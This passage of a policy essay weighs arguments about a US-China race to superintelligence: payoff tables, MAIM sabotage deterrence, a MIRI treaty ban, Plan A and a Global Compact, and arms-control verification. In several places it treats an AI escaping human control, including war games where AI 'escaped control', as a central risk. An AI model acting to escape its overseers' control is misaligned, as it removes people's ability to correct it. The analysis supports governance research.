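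*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of intellectual work. Supporters of a race assume that AGI is possible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets this advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. They often add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slower development would also slow safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

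### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the assumptions behind the race to argue against it. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that a country would then have to get past three dangers in turn to win.

The race might start a war. An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it removes that power's ability to retaliate. A rival that saw this coming would regard the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the work was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid such an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The leader might keep its project secret, but a project that large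 is very hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it thinks it can still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety.

Spying makes this worse. If the rival can steal the leader's research, racing produces little lead, and if the rival cannot, it has more reason to attack.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI system it had built. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman add that the country would have to gain its lead quickly, since rivals would catch up with a slow advance or stop it. But the faster the system improves, the less time there is to develop ways of controlling it.

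Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the political system of the country that owned it, including the American democracy that winning the race was supposed to protect. The few people in charge of the superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and restraint alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They don't mention Palme or common security, but like the commission, they conclude that restraint serves each rival's own interest if the other also shows it.

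They assume in their illustration that racing alone is much worse than joint restraint, which is the point in dispute. They write that any "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would lead both countries to prefer restraint. That does not follow if the prize is large enough. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead despite the risk of human extinction. Restraint becomes the safer choice only if something, such as a verified agreement, lowers the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

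The argument also assumes that governments are driven by fear rather than ambition, and Jervis found it very hard to tell from outside which motive a government has. A Chinese official who read about an "eternal 1991" might reasonably doubt that the Americans wanted only to survive.

### A race with a chance of catastrophe

The two-state example from the Cold War can be extended to include an accident that harms everyone. Suppose that a country racing alone gains 10 if all goes well, but that with probability *p* the AI causes a catastrophe in which each country loses 20. Racing alone then gives an average of 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. If joint restraint is worth 3, racing alone is better only when *p* is below 7/30, or about 0.23.

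The calculation changes if the rival is already racing. Suppose each country wins half the time, losing is worth 0, and *p* stays the same. Racing gives 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p*. Holding back gives −20*p*, because the country gives up any chance of winning but still suffers if its rival causes a catastrophe. The difference is 5(1 − *p*), so racing is better for any *p* below 1.

The table gives one country's average results for four values of *p*. Joint restraint is worth 3 in every row.

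| *p* | Race alone | Both race | Hold back while the rival races | Kind of game |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 3.75 | −1 | Both prefer a race to joint restraint |
| 0.15 | 5.5 | 1.25 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.30 | 1 | −2.5 | −6 | Assurance game |
| 0.50 | −5 | −7.5 | −10 | Assurance game |

The payoffs are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. Aschenbrenner could be right to favour a race if *p* is small, and Katzke and Futerman could be right to call it an assurance game if *p* is large. Joint restraint can be stable only if both governments put *p* above 0.23. If government A puts it at 0.1 and government B at 0.4, A will race whatever B does. B will expect this and race too, although by its own estimate it loses 5 on average.

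Governments that agree on the danger can still race because they fear each other. If both put *p* at 0.3, each must be about 64 per cent sure that the other will hold back before holding back is its own better choice. At 0.5, about 24 per cent is enough. Fear of the rival matters even more if losing means permanent subjection. If losing has a payoff of −10 instead of 0, a country gains twice as much by joining a race that its rival has already begun.

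The result for a racing rival depends on *p* staying the same when a second country joins, but *p* may change. Suppose one country racing alone has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If competition made both countries so careless that the chance rose above 28 per cent, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival certain to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their own payoff tables to argue that racing is not worth it. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoff when both countries race, because of the risks. They then lower the payoff for racing alone until it equals that of joint restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on their numbers, a country with any doubt that its rival will show restraint still does better by racing. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Their better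 argument is that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes others more likely to race by racing itself.

The Palme Commission in effect put *p* close to 1 for nuclear war, and it had Hiroshima as evidence, but nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

### Would a lead be decisive?

The case for racing also depends on the value of winning. If that value is 5 instead of 10, racing alone is advantageous only when *p* is below 0.08.

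Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect the winner to gain less. A slightly better system may not be enough for dominance, so the winner might need to be many steps ahead. Turning better AI into weapons takes factories and time. A rival could also steal the model. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state.

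Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that governments can keep the computers that control their nuclear forces cut off from outside networks. Even an attack with advanced AI might leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

The main reply is that AI may come to do AI research by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, concede that the United States and China may be only months apart, but argue that the first country to fully automate the research could improve its systems so fast that the gap became enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would also make it harder for any government to stay in control of its AI, and a government that has lost control has no strategic advantage. Rapid improvement would therefore increase *p* as well as the prize.

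### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival that feared losing might also sabotage the leader. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, based a strategy on this possibility. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

They argued that one country's superintelligence could threaten another in two ways. If the country keeps control of it, it may dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, other states will want to stop the project. They could secretly corrupt its training, launch cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A government that expects this has little to gain from a bid for dominance, so each side holds back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that states were already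 approaching this situation, and proposed ways to make it more stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, and cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence but do not discuss common security. The deterrence that Palme criticised relied on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state would attack first, while its rival was still building its AI. Mazarr, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses Cold War logic. Peace lasted, Mazarr argues, because neither side could hope to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not be judged as a form of retaliation, and liken it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear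 programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while the United States and China both have them.

MAIM resembles the ABM Treaty in that each side would leave its data centres exposed, as it once left its cities exposed. MAIM's supporters ask governments not to protect their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a grave escalation. They also want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill few people. If deterrence failed, the damage could therefore be much smaller than it would have been in 1982, provided that the fighting stopped there.

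Like the Palme Commission, Hendrycks and Khoja accept deterrence only for the time being. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until governments have a more verifiable arrangement, and describe deterrence as a path towards cooperation. But the commission wanted agreements to replace threats, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to make agreements enforceable.

### Detection, escalation and unclear thresholds

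Governments can threaten a rival's project only if they know how far it has got. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this would be hard to judge. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no such trace. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. Governments would also need to watch many laboratories at once, and a spy sent to measure a rival's progress could easily steal its secrets too. Arnold feared that a government might miss the decisive advance, or that it might mistake a new cloud computing service for a bid for superintelligence and attack it.

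False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of running a dangerous project in a given year, and the intelligence services would detect 90 per cent of such projects but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. In any year, the chance of a correct alarm is then 4.5 per cent and the chance of a false one is 9.5 per cent, so about two alarms in three would be false.

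Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their transparency proposals would reduce the problem. The first point is fair, but MAIM makes mistakes more dangerous, because a government that overestimates its rival is supposed to consider sabotage when it might otherwise only speed up its own work.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined state. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers could restore a damaged model from a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage merely delays a project that might bring world dominance, the attacker has to threaten something worse, such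 as strikes on targets unrelated to AI. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury and that the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. They also argue that delay is useful in itself. A state that must guard against sabotage spends more and moves more slowly, and one that continues despite repeated warnings reveals its intentions. They want governments to begin with minor measures and make clear what would follow, so that both sides have a chance to stop. This would help if the target recognised a minor attack as a warning, but the target might mistake it for the start of a war.

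Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotage is self-defence. Each side could be right in different cases. Nobody has settled who decides when a project has become a threat, and Russia's use of indivisible security raises a similar problem.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a threshold is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human help. MIRI considers this too late, because little time might remain between that point and a decisive advantage. The threshold is also hard to define because AI can take over research one task at a time, so a rival may never find the moment that justifies an attack. Inspections could help, but MIRI considers this circular, since a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat and a believable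 threat to obtain the inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence requires an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive that attack would have to be. This example is less reassuring when applied to AI, because a government knows when it is attacking another country's power grid but may improve its AI every month for commercial reasons without intending to threaten anyone.

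Delaney, one of MAIM's early critics, later estimated its chances of success. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then resort to serious sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. The figures are one person's judgement, but they imply that MAIM would probably not produce restraint.

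### Reassurance and resilience

Mazarr's alternative is closer to common security, though he does not use the term. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, adopt confidence-building measures, and cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists with biological weapons. Each would also protect its data centres and power grid so well that the other could not expect to gain by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise draws on the Cold War to recommend a more resilient AI industry.

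This is nearly the opposite of what MAIM's supporters advise about protecting data centres, and the disagreement comes from different forecasts. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate. A protected data centre would then be as harmless to others as a hardened missile silo. Hendrycks and Khoja think a sudden leap is possible, in which case the same protection could shield a bid for dominance, much as a missile defence could shield a first strike.

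Mazarr also wants the United States to avoid falling decisively behind. That is prudent, but Beijing may see heavy American investment as racing, whatever Washington has promised.

### How far experts and governments agree

More experts agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe than agree on how likely one is. Leading Chinese and Western scientists have jointly warned of the danger since 2023. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the difficulty of controlling AGI "hotly-disputed", and think there can be no decisive evidence until AGI exists.

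Governments agreed on even less. At Bletchley, the United States and China had acknowledged the danger without saying how likely it was. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan nevertheless called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicted that the race would intensify as AGI came closer.

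China may have seen the contest differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in public statements or investment that China was racing to AGI. Mazarr reported that Chinese experts did not expect a sudden strategic defeat and cared as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China were more likely than Americans to doubt that current methods would lead to superintelligence. These doubts make a preventive attack less likely, but they also weaken the case for accepting limits.

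## Proposals for joint limits on AI development, 2025 and 2026

A 2026 RAND strategy paper listed "co-development" of AI with China as an option alongside dominance, a moratorium and deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued for dominance, and the MAIM proposal relied on deterrence. From late 2025, other groups worked out in detail how the United States and China might jointly limit AI.

The strictest proposal came from MIRI, one of MAIM's critics. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles that would forbid superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two countries slow down together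 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2040* calls this course "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. That same month, the Strategic Foresight Group, a research organisation in Mumbai, made a much less demanding proposal in *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks with shared definitions, testing and incident reports.

| | Superintelligence ban | Plan A | Global Compact |
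|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and China, then every state that joins | The United States and China, then other countries with large AI programmes or a role in making chips | States that adopt the shared standards |
| Limits | Large training runs, private chip clusters and some research | The speed of progress, through a shared ceiling on capability | The release of untested frontier models |
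| American gain | Protection from superintelligence built anywhere | Time for safety work, and less risk of a dictatorship at home | Warning of dangers from foreign models |
| Chinese gain | The same protection, and an equal veto | The same time, and parity with the leader | The same warning |
| Start | A joint declaration, then disclosures, then limits | An American offer to China in about 2029 | Alignment of existing national rules |
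| End | When experts agree that superintelligence would be safe | About 2040, or later if safety problems remain | Continuing review as algorithms improve |
| Response to a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Destruction of data centres built since the deal | A collective response, without a central regulator |

### A ban on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues write that many experts see about a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI, and argue that governments accept far less risk from nuclear power. They think no country can remove the danger by stopping alone. If the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months, and if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

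Their draft therefore bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP worldwide, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and smaller runs would need none. People could keep using older models but could not retrain one with more than 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, or their equivalent would have to keep them in declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

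A limit on compute alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would take 10²⁴ after a little over four years. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would help people evade the rules, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

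The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that could act only by consensus. China would gain an equal say over a technology in which it trails, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead. But the consensus rule weakens enforcement against the two countries that matter most. The council would have to agree before it ordered an inspection of a suspicious site or found that a party had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues make no exception for a member under suspicion, so either country could block a finding against itself.

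Any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take "protective actions" by sabotaging it, seizing its chips or bombing its data centres. The party would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first, and it could not annex territory or overthrow a government. The council would review the action afterwards, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate.

The draft is MAIM in treaty form and has the same main weakness. Its precedents include the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A promise not to retaliate is hardest to believe when one nuclear power has just bombed another. The Palme Commission wanted to narrow the definition of self-defence, whereas the draft widens it to cover an attack on a project that has not yet harmed anyone.

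A party could withdraw from the agreement on the same grounds as under the ABM Treaty, but it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It would also remain open to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues defend these terms by citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

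The ban has no fixed end. It might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving safety problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the ban.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government would sign such an agreement now, so they sketch a gradual approach. The two leaders would begin by declaring that neither country would be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure. The governments would then add secure lines between officials, annual confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. These are confidence-building measures like those the Helsinki states adopted for military exercises. Either government could want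 them without believing that superintelligence is near, which makes them the most realistic part of the proposal.

### Plan A

Plan A would let AI keep advancing at a pace that both the United States and China could follow. In the scenario, AI dominates the American election of 2028, and the new president then offers China a deal. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both can audit. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, they would then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it at the same rate in both countries. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts. Billions of AIs at that level would work on safety, under guard, until someone found a reliable way to build a superintelligence that people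 could trust.

Companies would have to publish their research and training methods, as well as records of what they ran in their research data centres. They could keep their trained models and customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that this would let outsiders notice dangerous work almost at once and let other companies and countries catch up with the leader. He wants them to catch up because he considers a wide gap between one AI project and everyone else dangerous in itself.

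Scher and colleagues would suppress much of the research that Plan A would publish. Publication makes it harder to hide a dangerous project inside a declared data centre, but it also helps anyone with hidden chips use them well. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan does not delay superintelligence much beyond 2040.

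Kokotajlo doubts that Chinese leaders would accept the deal now. He thinks they probably give little weight to loss of control and expect their position to improve with time. They might change their minds if they concluded that the American advantage in chips would last, since an enforced tie would then suit them. He expects the United States to be harder to persuade because it is ahead. The Cold War offers little guidance on persuading the country that is ahead, because the Soviet Union made most of its concessions while it was falling behind.

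Kokotajlo makes three arguments to Americans: their own AI might turn on them, a president or chief executive who controls superintelligence might become a dictator, and other countries might start a world war to prevent American domination. On the last point, he argues that a leader should hesitate because everybody else is "so terrified about what you're going to do". The last argument is the Palme Commission's third premise, though Kokotajlo does not cite Palme.

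One unusual provision addresses that fear. Alexander notes that if AI made the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would rise about ninefold in ten years. No treaty on weapons would make China feel safe after that. The two governments would therefore cap growth at one doubling a year and confine AI-dependent growth to special zones that all parties could monitor.

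If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing. Kokotajlo calls this mutually assured compute destruction. New chips might stop working unless they received regular codes from the rival country. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its new ones in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking its territory.

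The aim is to return both countries to roughly where they started. If they were a year away from superintelligence in 2029, several more years of chips might put them only a month away by 2033, so a collapse of the deal would be much more dangerous than no deal. Kokotajlo argues that neither country would use this power over a tariff dispute, because it would expect to lose its own new data centres in return.

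Compared with MAIM, this arrangement would make an attack less likely to kill people or start a war. It would also move part of the risk to third countries, because the host would be the first place both powers sent forces in a crisis. When the interviewer doubted that Canadians would agree, Kokotajlo replied that the two powers could choose any willing country, and that a host such as Mongolia might gain money and some influence over AI.

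### Objections to Plan A

Many critics find Plan A's politics unbelievable. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. Friedman reports that individual team members give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, while 80,000 Hours reports 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it. Other critics, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, think China would accept equality but never permanent American superiority, while the United States would insist on staying ahead.

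Kokotajlo agrees that the deal is unlikely but says politics can change quickly. He says the Trump administration had opposed all AI regulation, then ordered a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's models over security fears. His team has run about 100 war games, and in some of them the American and Chinese players agreed to shut AI down. He compares such a reversal to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War.

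Plan A requires rivals to cooperate before a disaster, but this evidence suggests only that they may cooperate after one. The players usually agreed too late, after an AI had escaped control, and the wartime alliance followed Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had commented on drafts, argued that the scenario put too much weight on the race with China. Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order of events, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. It might, for example, require them to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research. He believes that Chinese companies copy so many American ideas that an American slowdown would slow them too.

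Gorbachev also acted first when he announced troop cuts in 1988. The Palme Commission had doubted that one-sided restraint would last, and there would be the same reason to doubt American restraint if Chinese companies stopped depending on American research.

A second group of critics fears the power that Plan A would give governments. The writer Ramez Naam called it "a recipe for authoritarianism" and thought it violated the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and privacy. Kokotajlo replies that a race would concentrate power much more. One to three companies might take over most of the world's work while deciding in private what values their AIs should have. Under Plan A, many companies would reach the same level, the public could see how they trained their models, and each country would regulate its own industry. He also suggests that the Supreme Court or a congressional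 committee should be able to check a president's decisions about AI.

Alexander's reply is better on power within countries than on power between them. He describes the other states as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which would receive data centres and a share of the wealth in exchange for following the rules. Two governments would decide how fast everyone else's AI could advance. Around 2040, once researchers were certain that AI was trustworthy, people would also give it the final say over decisions such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Alexander reasons that the remaining dangers would then come from human beings. Anyone who doubts that researchers could ever be that certain will see this as the plan's greatest concentration of power.

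The third dispute is about how much would be lost by delaying AI. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos, a much later Anthropic model, safe. He argued that markets already reward companies for AI that behaves well. Thomas Larsen, a member of the Plan A team, answered that the plan would advance quickly to the level of top human experts and pause only there. In the scenario, annual growth reaches about 85 per cent by 2032 or 2033. If that forecast is right, much less would be lost than the word "slowdown" suggests. If AI changes the economy more slowly, governments would have accepted heavy controls for a smaller benefit.

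Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, thinks Plan A is too fast. He expects that people working with AIs on safety would settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He prefers a complete shutdown, which the Plan A team considered and decided would be unstable. Alexander points out that the START treaties lasted a few decades and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

Friedman reports the team's estimate that the agreement has about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the same yearly risk continued, an agreement would have about a 20 per cent chance of lasting 25 years intact (0.52 to the power of 2.5). A halt of several decades would give researchers more time, but it would probably fail before they had used it. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt Plan A.

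Much of the argument over Plan A depends on how soon people expect superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, observed that the plan's critics mostly assume AI will remain an ordinary technology, while its supporters expect superintelligence within years. Mowshowitz agrees that the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

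### The Global Compact and the case for self-interest

The Strategic Foresight Group's proposal requires no such forecast. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) summarizes the proposed compact, which would cover four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation of people, and autonomous AI that its operators cannot control. Governments disagree most about uncontrollable autonomous AI.

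The compact's rules would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also showed abilities well beyond earlier systems. The low end of that range is 100 times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. Developers would have to test such models for the four dangers before release. Companies would also report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or a significant loss of control, within about 72 hours. Each country would keep its own regulator.

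ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) counts the United States, China, the European Union, and countries such as India and Brazil among those moving in compatible directions. The similarities are real but uneven. South Korea has passed a law. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and a broader bill is still a draft. One of the Chinese examples is a Shanghai laboratory's testing policy. Similar domestic concerns do not amount to commitments between governments.

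Thomas Greminger argues that shared worry may still be enough for rivals to cooperate. He opened the proposal's launch in Geneva in July 2026 and warned, in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks* (2026), that AI was developing much faster than governments' ability to regulate it. In a fuller essay the next month, he reasoned that no responsible country wants to cause a catastrophe, so an instinct for self-preservation can bring together rivals with different views of the world, even when formal regulation is out of reach. He cites cooperation on the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation, and notes that governments have recently agreed on United Nations treaties about cybercrime and the oceans.

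AI is difficult to limit because a government could dominate its rivals by developing it faster, a feature most of these precedents lack. Damaging the ozone layer offered no such advantage. On nuclear proliferation, the United States and the Soviet Union mainly restrained other countries and kept their own weapons. The GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) reports that the Red Cross, arms control and the landmine ban were also considered as models at the launch. The United States, China and Russia never joined the landmine ban.

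Greminger begins his own essay with evidence of the difficulty. Donald Trump had just said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". A president who believes this may see racing as self-preservation. Greminger's argument is stronger for measures that require little sacrifice, since Washington and Beijing can test models and report thefts without falling behind. Self-interest may therefore be enough for the Global Compact, but it would not be enough for a ban on superintelligence unless both governments also thought that winning was impossible or too dangerous.

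### The rival's restraint or the rival's security

Scher and colleagues take their precedents from arms control treaties, and Kokotajlo takes some of his from the wartime alliance. The following comparison with the Palme Commission's premises is not theirs.

| Proposal | Nobody can win | No state can protect itself alone | A rival's fear is a danger | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Yes | Yes | In part | The rival's restraint |
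| Plan A | Yes, at today's pace | Yes | Yes | Restraint, with some concern for the rival's security |
| Global Compact | Not required | Yes, for shared dangers | Hardly | Safer conduct by developers |
| Co-development | Not required | Yes | Yes, if access is equal | The rival's security, in principle |

The ban relies on the first two premises more fully than Palme's commission could, since it is based on the assumption that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. It gives both powers a veto and lets each check the other, which should reduce some fears. But it also authorises either power to bomb the other's data centres, so a government that feared a false accusation would have reason to prepare for war.

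Plan A comes closer to common security. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes it as an arms control deal that would let both countries take time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners. Its limits on unequal growth go further because they protect each country from a kind of weakness unrelated to AI accidents. Its exposed data centres, like those under MAIM, are closer to mutual deterrence.

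The Global Compact would make both countries somewhat safer from accidents and terrorists, but it would barely reduce their fear of each other, because a government could meet every requirement and still race for military superiority.

Co-development could address that fear most directly. If the United States and China built the most advanced systems together and had equal access to them, neither would need to worry that the other would build them first. They could start with safety research and move on to shared models, although American attempts to share even nuclear safety methods had raised worries about secrets. A breach would also be harder to repair, because a state that exceeds a limit on training can stop, but a state that leaves a joint project keeps everything its scientists have learned. Other countries would face two powers with a joint monopoly. Scher and colleagues mention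 a globally monitored development project only as a possible condition for lifting their ban, after the two governments had inspected each other's work for years.

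## Checking an AI agreement compared with inspecting missiles

Joint limits on AI would require each government to restrict its own development without knowing everything that happens in the other's laboratories. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with missiles, and inspection solved much of it. American officials had reason to doubt Gorbachev's talk of equal security until their own inspectors were stationed at the gates of a Soviet missile plant.

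A clean inspection report can change what a cautious government should do. In the earlier example of a race with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, government A should hold back only if it is at least about 64 per cent sure that government B will too. Suppose A starts at 50 per cent, and inspectors would catch 80 per cent of violations and never accuse an honest government. A clean report raises A's confidence to about 83 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.6), so A can hold back. If the inspectors would catch only 30 per cent of violations, a clean report raises it to about 59 per cent, and racing is still the better choice for A.

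Missile inspectors also had some room for error. Each side had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance, and a large secret force would have taken years to build. A single hidden AI project could matter far more if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

### What earlier agreements detected

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons for AI in five sets of agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. It does not discuss common security.

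| Agreement | Means of checking | Main failure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspections of nuclear sites | Iran ran a secret programme | An Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002, and inspectors then found violations |
| START treaties | Satellites, data exchange and inspections, some at short notice | Russia stopped inspections under New START | Each government had to estimate the other's forces |
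| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine visits, and "challenge" inspections that a member cannot refuse | Syria joined in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons | Syria lost some of its rights as a member in 2021, while Russia shielded it at the United Nations |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Annual reports by the members themselves | The Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme | Defectors revealed it in 1989 and 1992 |
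| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports | Exchange of information | Russia blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods | Other members set their own controls |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and Soviet behaviour supports this. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union destroyed missiles in front of American inspectors while violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. Its biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles. The comparison is imperfect because germs are easier to hide than missiles and the programme dated from 1973, long before Gorbachev took power.

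The cases also show how much inspectors can miss. Outsiders or defectors, not inspectors, first exposed the Iranian and Soviet programmes. In Syria, the violation continued even after it was known.

In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect commercial secrets and partly because a cheat could still have worked at sites that nobody had to declare. Both objections apply to AI, which in this respect resembles biology more than missiles. A government can try to meet them by checking chips, data centres, training records and what staff know.

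### Chip production and sales

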